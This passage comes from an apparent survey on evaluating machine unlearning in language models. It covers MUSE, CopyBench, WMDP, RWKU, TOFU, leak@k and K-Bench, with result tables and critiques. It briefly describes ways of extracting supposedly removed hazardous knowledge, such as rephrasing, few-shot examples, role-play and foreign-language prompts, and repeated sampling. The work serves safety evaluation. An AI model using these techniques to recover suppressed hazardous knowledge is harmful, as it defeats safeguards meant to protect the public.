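| Gradient ascent, with training on the retain set | 4.9 | 31.0 | 27.3 | 0 | 0 | 10.7 |
| Gradient ascent, with stable predictions on the retain set | 27.4 | 50.2 | 44.8 | 16.0 | 21.9 | 37.2 |
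| NPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NPO, with training on the retain set | 1.2 | 54.6 | 40.5 | 0 | 0 | 22.8 |
| NPO, with stable predictions on the retain set | 26.9 | 49.0 | 45.4 | 17.0 | 25.0 | 44.6 |
| Task vectors | 57.2 | 66.2 | 55.8 | 99.7 | 52.4 | 64.7 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 19.7 | 21.2 | 28.3 | 18.0 | 55.7 | 63.6 |

Four methods scored below the retrained model on both VerbMem and KnowMem for the news, and four did so for the books. All of them lost about half or more of the original score on retained questions. Task vectors changed very little, although Lee and colleagues call them especially effective in their introduction.

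VerbMem and KnowMem disagree in these results too, as they did in the invented example. On the news, NPO with training on the retain set brought VerbMem down to 1.2, but KnowMem fell only from 63.9 to 54.6. Who's Harry Potter cut VerbMem on the books from 99.8 to 18.0, close to the retrained model's level, but the model still answered questions about them almost as well as before. Its KnowMem fell from 59.4 to 55.7, which is well within the margin of error. The 95% confidence interval for the retrained news model's KnowMem runs from 26.8 to 39.5, so a difference of a few points between methods means little.

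Later methods do less damage for the same amount of forgetting. *SHRED* (Hu, Rostami and colleagues, 2026) lowers the probability of only the least predictable tokens in each passage, which tend to be names, dates and events. On the news, its model has a VerbMem of 20.2, almost exactly the retrained model's score, and scores 38.9 on retained questions. Who's Harry Potter had a similar VerbMem in 2024 but scored only 28.3 on retained questions. On the books, SHRED's model scores 23.7 on KnowMem and 51.9 on retained questions, where the retrained model scores far higher, at 74.5. SimNPO's scores on the books are close to SHRED's, at 29.8 and 51.2.

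The main results give VerbMem only for the news and KnowMem only for the books, so they can't rule out a model that passes one test and fails the other. Hu and colleagues define KnowMem as the probability of the correct answer, yet their values for the original and retrained models equal the word-overlap scores from 2024. They report rerunning all the baselines, but their books figures for gradient difference (21.9 and 37.2) and NPO (25.0 and 44.6) exactly match two rows of the older table, so these may not be new measurements.

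Recitation may also be easier to stop than retelling. Merchant and Levy (2026), in *Divergence Decoding*, steer a model's output with two small auxiliary models, one trained on the forget set and one on the retain set. They judge success by closeness to the retrained model. On the news data, their method does slightly better than the strongest earlier methods on KnowMem but less well on VerbMem, where they think simple filters can be especially effective.

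In some MUSE settings, trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it, could even replace the auxiliary models. This worked mainly on questions whose wording was close to the training text. KnowMem therefore seems to test memory for wording as well as content, which is plausible because its answers are phrases copied from the text.

### What a low score can hide

A VerbMem score of zero means the output shares no words with the original passage. The model may have written something unrelated, refused to answer, produced nonsense or told the same story in different words.

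A model that refuses to reproduce a text may still hold it in its weights. VerbMem scores only one continuation per passage, so it can also miss text that the model would produce on another attempt. Stored text may be a legal problem even if the model declines to print it. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (Scharrenberg and Sun, 2026) describes a preliminary judgment in GEMA's case against OpenAI, in which the Munich Regional Court held that memorizing song lyrics in a model's weights is itself an act of reproduction.

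Nonsense from an unlearned model is easy to spot when its score on retained questions also collapses, as with plain gradient ascent, but harder when the damage is limited to answers about the forget set. Dorna and colleagues therefore run those answers through a classifier that detects gibberish.

Averaging can hide a more serious failure, in which a model copies a few passages in full. In *CopyBench*, a benchmark for copying from novels, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2024) found that most of the continuations they tested overlapped little with the source, while a few matched it almost completely. Suppose an unlearned model recites 5 of 100 passages perfectly and scores 0.10 on each of the others. Its VerbMem is 14.5 on the 100-point scale, almost the same as the 14.3 of MUSE's retrained books model. Chen and colleagues report the share of outputs with a ROUGE-L above 0.8 instead of the average,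 and a tester can do the same with MUSE's passages.

### Retold plots and characters

Non-literal reproduction means copying a work's plot or characters, or paraphrasing it closely, without repeating its wording, and it can infringe copyright. According to Chen and colleagues, US courts have long held that small variations in wording don't excuse a copyist, and they consider factors such as the sequence of events and how the characters interact. Scharrenberg and Sun describe a similar position in EU law, which also protects an author's expressive choices. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) argues that, conversely, not all memorized text creates a copyright risk.

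TOFU, MUSE and WMDP don't score non-literal reproduction. MUSE's KnowMem comes closest, but it tests isolated details, which a publisher may not be able to object to. Facts and ideas are generally free for anyone to use, so Chen and colleagues count correct answers about a book as a useful ability, whereas MUSE counts them as a failure to forget. A high KnowMem score may therefore matter little for copyright, although it would matter for a request to delete private information. Even with a low score, the model may still retell the plot.

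CopyBench tests directly for both copied text and retold content. Its literal test resembles VerbMem. The model continues a 200-word passage from one of 16 novels, and ROUGE-L compares the continuation with the novel's next 50 words. For the non-literal test, Chen and colleagues took human-written summaries of 118 copyrighted novels from the CliffsNotes study guides. They used GPT-4 to turn each summary into a list of about 20 key events, and also extracted the characters' names. The model being tested gets the beginning of a story based on one of these events and an instruction to write an original story. A smaller language model, Flan-T5-XL, then checks which of the listed events appear in the story. A story counts as event copying if it contains more than five of the events, and as character copying if it names more than three of the novel's characters, not counting any in the prompt.

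Automatic name matching agreed almost perfectly with human annotations, with an F1 score (the same combination of precision and recall as in ROUGE-L) of 0.94. Automatic event detection was weaker, at 0.76. Its precision was 0.68, so about a third of the events it reported were not there according to the annotators.

The table gives the percentage of outputs that count as copying. Instruction tuning trains a model to follow users' requests. MemFree decoding blocks any word that would complete a sequence copied from the protected text.

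| Model | Literal | Events | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.2 | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | 10.5 | 6.9 | 15.6 |
| Llama-3-70B, instruction-tuned | 0.2 | 1.2 | 4.2 |
| Llama-3-70B with MemFree decoding | 0.6 | 7.2 | 15.5 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1.0 | 1.3 | 6.9 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, instruction-tuned | 0.1 | 2.0 | 2.9 |

With MemFree, literal copying almost disappeared, but the stories contained as many copied events and characters as before, so an evaluation that relies on VerbMem could miss this copying. Instruction tuning reduced all three kinds of copying in Llama-3, but in Mixtral it reduced character copying and increased event copying. From GPT-3.5-Turbo to GPT-4-Turbo, literal copying fell from 2.0% to 0.4%, while event copying rose from 1.5% to 3.4%.

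Chen and colleagues did not test any unlearned models, so these figures show only that the two kinds of copying do not always occur together. Scharrenberg and Sun tested unlearned models with a framework called PSALM. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 models on question-answer pairs about historical Dutch literary works in translation, then applied NPO. Another language model compared the outputs with the source on features such as plot, character, narrative voice and writing style, rating each on a five-level scale. It also considered exceptions such as parody and quotation. Fine-tuning raised the similarity on every feature relevant to infringement. NPO reduced it substantially but left detectable traces of the style.

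Instruction-tuned models already showed some similarity to the works before that fine-tuning. Scharrenberg and Sun also acknowledge that legal experts have yet to validate the link between the judge's scores and infringement. They cite Jia and colleagues (2025), who found that a model could pass the usual tests on the forget set and still reproduce material derived from it, such as fan fiction.

Retold content is difficult to detect. *ISACL* (2025), which uses a model's internal states to predict leaks, was less accurate for borrowed events and characters than for literal text. Some unlearning methods aim to prevent paraphrase. A variant by Hu and colleagues lowers the probability of both a memorized word and its likely alternatives, but MUSE does not score retelling, so it cannot measure how well the variant prevents it.

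A tester could fill part of the gap by running CopyBench's story test on MUSE's books models, since CopyBench already includes a Harry Potter novel. The result would need careful interpretation because MUSE's retrained model was trained on the fan wiki but not the novels, and could have learned characters and plots there. An unlearned model that reproduces those characters and plots may match the retrained model and meet the deletion standard, even if the publisher objects to the story.

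## Testing for hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions

On WMDP, the model chooses one of four answers to each question and doesn't write any text, so retelling is not an issue. The score is the percentage of questions it gets right. A method that removes hazardous knowledge should lower the score to about 25%, the result expected from guessing. This score is much simpler to calculate than forget quality or PrivLeak, but it is harder to say what a fall in it means and how far it should fall.

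### How experts wrote and filtered the questions

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) created the public test in *The WMDP Benchmark* because AI developers kept many details of their own tests for dangerous capabilities private, and those tests covered only a few specific attacks. A public list of the most dangerous facts would help attackers, so the questions cover knowledge one step away from the real hazard: something an attacker would need to learn earlier, something closely related, or one component of a weapon. For example, a cyberweapon needs a payload and a way to trigger it, so a model that knows nothing about such components should be less useful for building one.

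Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and the dataset cost over $200,000. They started from threat models, which describe the stages an attacker has to go through, and wrote questions about each stage. They mostly left out defensive knowledge such as biosafety procedures, since removing it from a model could hurt legitimate users.

Of the 3,668 questions, 1,987 are on cybersecurity, 1,273 on biology and 408 on chemistry. Within cybersecurity, 1,242 questions concern finding weaknesses in software and writing code to exploit them, which Li and colleagues consider the hardest part of many attacks. Only 20 concern gathering information about a target. The average cybersecurity score therefore depends mainly on the questions about finding and exploiting weaknesses, and the average for the whole benchmark depends mainly on cybersecurity. Papers usually report a separate score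 for each subject.

At least two experts from different organizations checked every question for quality. The team removed questions that experts flagged as giving away sensitive information. For biology and chemistry, where most of the concerns arose, two additional experts judged each question. The team also assessed the dataset against US export controls with help from outside lawyers.

Li and colleagues think a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. They don't think a high score shows that a model is dangerous, because the model may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan.

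### From four letters to a percentage

The prompt opens with a line announcing multiple-choice questions on the subject, then gives the question, four options labeled A to D, and the word "Answer:". For example, an invented question on baking could ask what makes a sourdough loaf rise and offer (A) salt, (B) wild yeast, (C) olive oil and (D) rye bran.

Suppose the model assigns next-token probabilities of 0.02 to A, 0.05 to B, 0.01 to C and 0.01 to D, while the other 0.91 goes to words that might begin a refusal. The tester compares only the four letters, so if B is the right answer, the model is marked correct. (In practice the software compares logits, the raw scores behind the probabilities, which have the same order.) A model that has merely learned to refuse can therefore still get a high score, which is useful for testing whether it has the knowledge. The score also doesn't reflect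 confidence, so a narrow lead for B counts as much as near certainty.

Each question has four options, so a model with no information about the answers scores 25% on average. A model that got only 5% right over a thousand questions would need information about the correct answers to avoid them. The target for unlearning is therefore about 25% rather than the lowest possible score. The lowest possible score is also not the target for word overlap on TOFU.

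Scores from guessing also vary by chance. For n questions, the standard error of a guessed score is √(0.25 · 0.75 / n). This is 1.2 percentage points for the biology set and 1.0 for cybersecurity, so about 95% of guessing models would score between 22.6% and 27.4% on biology, and between 23.1% and 26.9% on cybersecurity. For chemistry, which has only 408 questions, the range is 20.8% to 29.2%.

The table shows accuracy in percent before and after Li and colleagues applied RMU, which disrupts a model's internal activations on forget texts. They targeted only biology and cybersecurity, leaving out chemistry because they weren't sure the benefit of unlearning it would outweigh the loss of general ability.

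| Model | Biology: before | Biology: after | Cyber: before | Cyber: after | Chemistry: before | Chemistry: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 | 31.2 | 44.0 | 28.2 | 45.8 | 45.8 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 | 30.7 | 49.7 | 29.0 | 58.6 | 55.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 | 34.0 | 52.0 | 30.8 | 55.2 | 54.7 |
| GPT-4, for comparison | 82.2 | – | 55.3 | – | 64.7 | – |

Li and colleagues describe the results for Zephyr and Yi as near random. They are near, but all six scores after unlearning are above the range for guessing. A rough conversion makes the size of the remainder clearer. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4, which gives

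k = (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75.

By this measure, Zephyr knew roughly 52% of the biology answers before unlearning and 8% after. In cybersecurity, it knew 25% before and 4% after. k is only a guide, because real models also have partial knowledge and can often rule out one or two options. But the cybersecurity score had much less room to fall than the biology score, since at 44% Zephyr started only 19 points above guessing.

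The chemistry scores serve as a control because nobody tried to remove chemistry knowledge. Zephyr's chemistry score didn't change after RMU, so RMU had not simply broken the model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions. SSD, an older method that Li and colleagues tested for comparison, lowered Zephyr's cybersecurity score from 44.0% to 35.0%. But it also lowered the chemistry score from 45.8% to 33.8%, so at least part of the fall in cybersecurity was probably due to general damage to the model.

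A wrong answer to a multiple-choice question doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone from the model's weights. Li and colleagues also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on half of the questions to read the right answer from the RMU models' activations. On the other half, it did only slightly better than chance. This rules out knowledge that is easy to extract, though a more powerful classifier or further training of the model might still recover something.

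### The 122 questions that stayed private

Filtering may leave the most dangerous facts out of the published questions, so a model could do badly on WMDP and still know them. Li and colleagues partly tested this by running Zephyr, before and after RMU, on 122 biology questions they had removed as too sensitive to publish. Both times, its accuracy was similar to its accuracy on the public set, which was 63.7% before RMU and 31.2% after.

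Unlearning also lowered accuracy on the private, sensitive questions, and the public score was a fair guide to the private one. If accuracy on the sensitive questions had stayed near 64% while accuracy on the public ones fell to 31%, WMDP would have been a misleading measure of risk.

However, the check is limited to one model, one unlearning method and one subject, biology. With 122 questions, an accuracy of around 64% has a 95% margin of error of about 8.5 points, so the check could miss a difference of several points between the two sets. Li and colleagues say that the two scores correlate, but two measurements, one before unlearning and one after, are weak evidence of a correlation.

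The private questions also came from the same process as the public ones, and both sets test factual knowledge in the same multiple-choice format. Agreement between them suggests that the filter did little harm to the measurement, but it doesn't show that the score predicts how much a model would help someone trying to carry out an attack. Elsewhere, Li and colleagues cite this check as evidence that models with lower WMDP scores are "less capable for malicious use", which goes well beyond what they tested.

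Accuracy on the public and private questions could also agree because RMU removed virology as a whole, which would make the model fail both sets. After RMU, Zephyr's accuracy on the general virology questions in MMLU, the exam-style test of what a model should keep, fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, about what guessing would give. The check therefore can't distinguish a method that removes only hazardous knowledge from one that removes the whole subject. That difference would matter to a virologist using the model, though not to someone worried only about misuse.

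### How much the forget texts teach

WMDP's biology forget texts include the papers the biology questions are based on, whereas its cyber texts come from GitHub. WMDP's developers searched there for terms related to hacking, had a language model, Mixtral-8x7B, rate each passage from 0 to 10 for technical detail about offensive methods, and kept those rated 9 or higher. The cyber texts therefore match the topics of the questions, but there is no reason to expect them to contain the answers.

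Hu and colleagues measured the mismatch in 2026, when they tried their method SHRED on the cyber questions. For each biology and cyber question, they searched the forget texts for words of at least seven characters from the correct answer, ignoring very common ones. They found at least one such word for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cyber questions.

Even a match may be weak evidence that the text answers the question. Hu and colleagues looked at five of the matching cyber questions and judged four of the matches to be coincidences. In one, the word "special" in the answer matched "specially" in a passage on an unrelated subject. In another, "downloads" matched part of a web address. The fifth match was real, but the text showed one use of a tool and the question asked about a similar use, so the text didn't state the answer.

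From this, Hu and colleagues estimate that the texts teach the answers to 10–15% of the cyber questions. Their own figures give a slightly lower share, about 9% (one fifth of 46.1%). Neither estimate is very reliable, because the sample was only five. The 95% confidence interval for one success out of five is from below 1% to above 70%, so the true share could be between almost nothing and about a third of the cyber questions.

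The search can also miss real matches. An answer that is just a number or a short command has no word of seven characters, so the search can't match it even if the texts contain it. The true figure could therefore be higher than 46.1%, which Hu and colleagues treat as an upper limit. They also didn't inspect any biology matches, so some of the 92.9% may be coincidences, although the papers behind the questions probably do cover most of the answers.

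A mismatch in cybersecurity makes sense because about 44% of the questions (881) involve interpreting assembly code, program functions or network data. To answer these, a model often has to work through material in the prompt. Removing a set of documents about hacking may have little effect on its ability to follow a program step by step.

If the forget texts teach 15% of the answers, a method that removes only what they teach can lower the score by at most 0.15 · 75, or about 11 points. That would happen if the model knew all of those answers before and now has to guess. SHRED lowered Zephyr's cyber score by about 3 to 5 points, which is within that limit. RMU lowered it by 15.8 points, so if the estimate is roughly right, part of RMU's effect must come from questions that the forget texts don't help with.

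Hu and colleagues conclude that a larger drop in scores on WMDP's cyber questions may reflect either real removal of knowledge or wider damage to the model's abilities in cybersecurity. They have an interest in this conclusion because their own method did poorly on the benchmark, which they treat as outside the method's intended scope. They are wrong to say that WMDP assumes the model learned the tested knowledge from the supplied texts. Li and colleagues describe the texts as limited samples of a hazardous field and want methods to generalize from them to the rest. By that standard, lower scores on questions that the texts don't cover are a success.

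A method designed to delete particular documents could delete them perfectly and barely change the cyber score, and a low cyber score is poor evidence that a method has deleted the documents it was given. The biology questions are a better test of whether a method has removed the content of its forget texts.

### When 25% is too low

Some WMDP questions are harmless, and a well-targeted unlearning method should not remove the knowledge needed to answer them. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, Easley and Farquhar (2025) examined a sample of 128 cyber questions and judged that 20 didn't test dangerous knowledge. These included basic questions about compressing files and changing file permissions.

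They used this to work out a better target for Gemma 2 9B, which had an accuracy of 58% on the cyber questions before unlearning. An ideal method would make the model guess on the 108 hazardous questions and leave its performance on the other 20 unchanged. If it gets 58% of those right, the target is

(0.25 · 108 + 0.58 · 20) / 128 = (27 + 11.6) / 128 ≈ 0.30.

The harmless questions tend to be easier than the rest, so 58% is probably too low for them. If the model gets all 20 right, its score is (27 + 20) / 128, or about 37%. Easley and Farquhar therefore treat any score between 30% and 37% as roughly ideal.

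Their method, LIRA, trains a model to represent harmful requests internally in much the same way as harmless ones. It reached 37%, at the upper end of the range. This is less impressive than it sounds, because their settings continued training only while accuracy was at least 38%, so the score was bound to end up near there. RMU brought the same model to about 34%. That is better by the usual rule that lower is better, but by this calculation the two scores are equally acceptable because both are within the range. Easley and Farquhar prefer LIRA for other reasons, including that the RMU model often produced nonsense when it had to write an answer.

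The same calculation works for other models. If h is the share of harmless questions and a is the model's accuracy on them, then

target = 0.25 + h · (a − 0.25).

With h = 20/128, or about 16%, and a equal to a model's overall accuracy before unlearning, the target is 28% for Zephyr and 29% for Mixtral. After RMU, the models scored 28.2% and 30.8%. These scores look slightly too high against a floor of 25% but about right against the targets, or even a little low if the models knew the answers to most of the harmless questions. The target rises with a model's ability, so no single target fits every model.

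h is also uncertain, since a sample of 128 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 23%. Combined with the uncertainty about a, this puts the ideal score for Gemma anywhere from 28% to 42%. Which questions count as harmless is open to dispute too, since the experts behind WMDP chose to include them. However, those experts labeled 271 of the cyber questions, or 14%, as background knowledge. This lends some support to Easley and Farquhar, who found a similar share harmless, although the two groups of questions may not be the same.

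This makes 25% a questionable goal for the cyber questions. *TULIP*, which aims for exactly that figure on WMDP, would have to remove some ordinary computing knowledge to reach it. Nobody has published a comparable estimate for biology, and the additional expert review of the biology questions was meant to catch those that were too dangerous rather than too harmless.

### Answers that the wording gives away

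A model can also get a question right without knowing the subject, because of how the options are written. Suppose option B in the baking question read "wild yeast, which feeds on the flour and releases gas", while the others were still "salt", "olive oil" and "rye bran". Someone who had never baked might choose B because it is the only option with an explanation.

Easley and Farquhar ran into this problem with TOFU, which they turned into a multiple-choice test by using the wrong answers supplied with the dataset. Gemma 2 9B got more than 63% right without any training on the invented authors. Their example question has six options, so guessing would be right 17% of the time. It asks how Carmen Montenegro uses her Chilean background in her novels, and only the correct option describes her as drawing on Chile. The wording of several wrong options even marks them as inaccurate or mistaken.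 Easley and Farquhar removed all the questions that the model could answer in this way.

Questions whose wording gives away the answer matter less for TOFU's forget quality, since the retrained model sees the same options and can exploit the same clues. WMDP has no retrained model with which to measure how many questions are guessable. A model should still answer these questions correctly after unlearning, so they raise the target accuracy just as harmless questions do. If only 8% of the biology questions had obvious answers and Zephyr guessed on all the others, it would score about 31%, which is what it scored after RMU. We can't tell from accuracy alone whether the 6 points above chance come from hazardous knowledge or from clues in the options.

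*Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of models trained on data filtered to remove hazardous biology, addresses this with revised question sets. It reports one score for a "robust" version of the multiple-choice test, meant to exclude questions that a model can answer through shortcuts. It reports another for cloze questions, where the model has to complete a text and so can't find the answer by comparing four options.

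Scores on a revised set are not comparable with scores on the original 1,273 biology questions, because removing the easily guessed questions lowers a model's accuracy even if the model hasn't changed. A tester therefore has to run the model on the same set before and after unlearning. To check for shortcuts, a tester can show the original model the four options without the question. If it still picks the right one much more than 25% of the time, some answers can be guessed from their wording, and an unlearned model should be able to guess them too.

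## How the form of the question changes the result

WMDP uses multiple-choice questions, so its score doesn't show what the model would write if a user asked the same question without the options. In other benchmarks, the model writes an answer, fills in a missing word or continues a passage. The same unlearned model can pass in one form and fail in another.

### Four ways to ask

The table uses the invented sentence about Marta, who hid the brass key under the third stair.

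| Form | Example | What it can bring out | What a low score can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Where did Marta hide the key? (A) in the well, (B) under the third stair, (C) in the oven, (D) behind the clock | Knowledge that the model recognizes but can't recall, or would refuse to state | Nonsense or leaks in the model's own writing |
| Direct question | Where did Marta hide the key? | Facts that the model can recall and put into words | Knowledge behind a refusal, or within reach of another wording |
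| Fill-in-the-blank | Marta hid the brass key under the third ___. | Details tied to the wording of the source | Facts that the chosen blanks don't cover, and right answers in unexpected words |
| Text completion | Old Marta hid the brass key … | Memorized passages | The same facts in other words |

The forms differ in how much help they give. A multiple-choice question includes the answer among its options, a fill-in-the-blank question supplies all but one word, and a direct question gives no help. If a fact has been only partly removed from a model, the model is therefore most likely to fail the direct question. Help also makes a correct guess more likely, so a tester needs a separate comparison score for each form, ideally from a retrained model.

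Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) divided the 13,131 test items in RWKU, the benchmark on famous people, into three levels, each with a different form of question. The first has 3,268 fill-in-the-blank sentences that test recall of a fact. The second has 2,879 direct questions that test whether the model can use the fact in a different wording. The third has 6,984 adversarial prompts designed to get around suppression through role play, reversed questions, hints, other languages and similar methods. After unlearning, models revealed more on the blanks and the adversarial prompts than on the direct questions, so testing with direct questions alone would have overestimated the forgetting.

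Rewording a question without changing its form can matter just as much. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) tested RMU and an older gradient-ascent method on WMDP and their own biology dataset. Simply rephrasing the question, or putting five solved examples before it, could raise accuracy more than tenfold. An increase that large is possible only from a score below 10%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so in those cases the unlearned models were probably failing to give usable answers. Part of the increase may therefore come from the models regaining the ability to answer, and only accuracy clearly above 25% would show that they still had the knowledge.

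### Choosing an answer and writing one

In *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) directly compared multiple-choice answers with written ones. They applied 12 unlearning methods to Llama-3 8B Instruct, with WMDP's biology texts as the forget set. They then scored each resulting model on the biology questions, using both the usual multiple-choice accuracy and an entailment score for the model's written answers.

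A text entails another if someone who read the first would conclude that the second is true. To compute the score, a separate language model reads each written answer together with the reference answer and labels the pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Then

entailment score = number of answers that entail the reference answer / number of questions.

The score is the share of answers that entail the reference answer, so a lower score on the forget set means that the model reveals less. "Beneath step three" entails the reference answer "under the third stair", although the two share no words for ROUGE-L to match. "Under a stair" doesn't entail it, because it leaves out which stair. "In the oven" contradicts it, and "I don't know" is neutral. A model that gave one answer of each kind across four questions would score 0.25.

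The entailment score also catches wrong answers that ROUGE-L scores highly. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that says Carmen Montenegro writes fantasy, when the TOFU answer is historical fiction. The model's answer scores 0.8 on ROUGE-L and 0 on entailment.

Fan and colleagues found that RMU and NPO can score about the same on multiple-choice questions and still differ widely on written answers. The model unlearned with RMU chose the right option 27% of the time and the one unlearned with NPO 28%, both close to guessing. But the two models' entailment scores for written answers are far apart in the paper's chart. Methods of NPO's type generally scored lower, which counts as better forgetting.

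The models' scores for the four answer letters help explain this. NPO pushed all four scores close to zero and made them almost equal, and the model's top-ranked tokens were meaningless. RMU left the scores much like the original model's but changed their order. Multiple-choice accuracy can't distinguish a model that can no longer answer from one that merely ranks a wrong letter first.

NPO's low entailment score is also less impressive than it looks, because nonsensical answers entail nothing and so score low too. Asked a virology question, NPO's model repeated the fragment "@nate", and RMU's model gave the equally useless answer "it is not the way it is added by someone". A low entailment score therefore needs a check that the answers are coherent, such as the gibberish classifier that Dorna and colleagues use.

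By contrast, methods that train a model to refuse did worse than the others on option choice, meaning that their models still picked the right letter too often. Their entailment scores varied a lot. DPO, which trains the model to prefer a refusal to the original answer, did best of them on written answers. Fan and colleagues call it shortsighted to dismiss these methods because of their option scores. Their criticism is fair for claims about what the model writes, but a safety evaluator has good reason to keep the option score, since a model that picks the right answer well above chance probably still has the knowledge.

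The written test, called "open question answering", still lists the four options in the prompt, and two worked examples show the model how to copy one out, in the style of "C. tiger". This makes the answers easier to label but removes the need to recall anything. Fan and colleagues also describe the reference answer in two ways. In the main text they use the original model's response, which they treat as correct, and in the appendix they use the benchmark's own answer. The two differ wherever the original model was wrong.

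### Asking more than once

Most benchmarks collect one answer per question, using greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable next token. Chatbots usually pick at random according to the probabilities, so a user who repeats a question may get a different answer. Reisizadeh and colleagues measure this risk with leak@k, the expected score of the most revealing of k sampled answers:

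leak@k = E[max(S₁, S₂, …, Sₖ)]

S is any score for how much an answer reveals, such as entailment (0 or 1) or ROUGE-L. Suppose a tester samples four answers about Marta's key and they score 0, 0, 0.5 and 1. For k = 1, the estimate is the average, 0.375. For k = 2, the tester considers all six possible pairs. Three contain the answer that scores 1, two have 0.5 as their highest score, and one has 0, so

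leak@2 = (3 · 1 + 2 · 0.5 + 1 · 0) / 6 ≈ 0.67.

For k = 4 it is 1. Reisizadeh and colleagues do the same with 200 answers per question, which gives a steadier estimate than drawing k answers once. When each answer either leaks or doesn't, and c of the n answers leak, the estimate simplifies to

leak@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. A rare leak can become likely quite quickly. If each answer has a 1% chance of revealing a secret, the chance of at least one leak in 128 answers is 1 − 0.99¹²⁸, or 72%.

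If sampling produces one unlikely token, an unlearned model can become likely to finish a memorized answer and leak it. A news article in MUSE gives the price of a driving test in Northern Ireland as £45.50. After the pound sign, an unlearned model gave the digit 4 a probability of only 0.18, so greedy decoding would probably have missed it. Once sampling had produced the 4, the probability of the 5 was 0.64, and by the last digit the probability of the right token was 0.86. These figures are averages over just two leaking answers.

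Temperature and top-p control the randomness of sampling. A higher temperature evens out the token probabilities, and top-p restricts the choice to the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to p. On TOFU, top-p affected leakage more. With a top-p of 0.2, leakage hardly grew with k even at a temperature of 1, because top-p excluded the tokens that might have started a leak.

The next table gives leak@k, multiplied by 100, with both settings at 1. The TOFU figures use entailment and come from a Llama-3.2-1B model that had to forget 10% of the authors. The news figures use ROUGE-L recall, which ignores extra words, and come from Llama-2-7B. BLUR-NPO is a variant of NPO that treats forgetting and retaining as nested problems, and LoUK changes only a small set of added weights. RULE, Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method, samples answers during unlearning and expands the forget set with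 those that leak. It builds on gradient difference for TOFU and on NPO for the news.

| Model | TOFU: 1 answer | TOFU: 128 answers | News: 1 answer | News: 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8 | 88.6 | 38 | 97 |
| Retrained | 16.9 | 62.2 | – | – |
| Gradient difference | 26.1 | 83.5 | 22 | 93 |
| NPO | 20.6 | 74.5 | 23 | 94 |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9 | 55.2 | 12 | 79 |
| LoUK | 4.9 | 60.2 | – | – |
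| RULE | 0.1 | 4.1 | 15 | 68 |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting. This looks too strong for TOFU, because even the retrained model, which never saw the forgotten authors, gave at least one answer that counted as a leak on 62% of the questions when it had 128 attempts at each. With that many attempts, a model can guess many of the genres, professions and birthplaces. BLUR-NPO and LoUK score below the retrained model, and NPO scores 12 points above it. RULE scores 4.1, which is so far below the retrained model that it overshoots the deletion standard.

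The news examples have the same problem. One question is which number will replace 666 on the bus route to the Polish town of Hel. The retrained model gave the right number, 669, in the most revealing of its 64 answers.

Average leak rates hide much of the change between greedy decoding and sampling. For NPO on TOFU, 19.0% of answers leaked under greedy decoding and 20.5% under sampling, because two larger shifts almost cancelled out. Sampling raised the rate from 0% to 10.7% on questions that were safe under greedy decoding, and lowered it from 100% to 62.4% on questions that had leaked.

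Six unlearning methods on TOFU ranked in the same order under greedy decoding as in the sampled averages, from BLUR-NPO (the least leakage) to RMU. But some rankings changed with the number of answers. LoUK leaked less than BLUR-NPO up to 64 answers but more at 128. On the news, BLUR-NPO did better than RULE for a single answer and worse for two or more. Greedy decoding therefore seems adequate for a rough ranking of methods, but it can badly understate how much a persistent user could extract.

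On WMDP, Reisizadeh and colleagues first sampled option choices from Zephyr-7B. With RMU, the share of questions the model got right at least once rose with the number of attempts, while with NPO it stayed at 26%. The rise is hard to interpret because repeated guessing would also raise the score. A model that picked letters at random would find the right one within four attempts 68% of the time, and within 16 attempts 99%. NPO's constant score doesn't show better forgetting either, since a model that keeps choosing the same letter gains nothing from more attempts.

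The second test gives no options and has another language model judge whether the written answer reveals the correct answer. RMU's model leaked more as k grew when sampling was highly random, but hardly leaked when sampling was less random. NPO's model again wrote gibberish and so leaked nothing. In one case, RMU's model chose a wrong option, which an accuracy score would count as successful forgetting, but its written explanation revealed sensitive information.

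### Leaks outside the answer

Leak@k still tests only answers. An agent, a model that works through a task in steps and can use tools, also produces other text. *K-Bench* therefore checks six channels: the agent's reasoning, its tool calls, the tool results, the passages it retrieves, its final answer, and a summary the tester requests afterwards. A query counts as a leak if the secret appears in any of them. The secrets are the birth dates, addresses, occupations and employers of 5,000 invented people. Each experiment puts the secret in only one place, either the model's weights, the prompt, or a store of text or records that the agent searches.

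With the secret in the weights and no unlearning, Llama-3.1-8B revealed it in the final answer on 15.2% of queries. Counting the summary as well raised this to 68.2%, and the other channels added nothing. Counting the summary also raised the rate from 19.5% to 65.0% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 19.0% to 41.5% for Mistral-7B. A request for a summary is in effect a second question, so this is another case where a different prompt elicits information that the first one missed. Llama's gap also arises because the agent failed to finish in the required format on 45% of queries, and the scoring usually ignores the final answer in those cases.

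Ordinary tests would also have found these secrets. A TOFU-style test, which asks the model directly outside the agent, recovered about 78% of the words in the secrets from Llama's weights. The difference matters more for judging unlearning methods. When *K-Bench* based its verdicts on all six channels instead of the final answer alone, 4 of 6 verdicts changed for Llama with the secret in the weights, 5 of 15 for Qwen and 1 of 9 for Mistral. None of 20 published methods demonstrably removed a secret from the weights.

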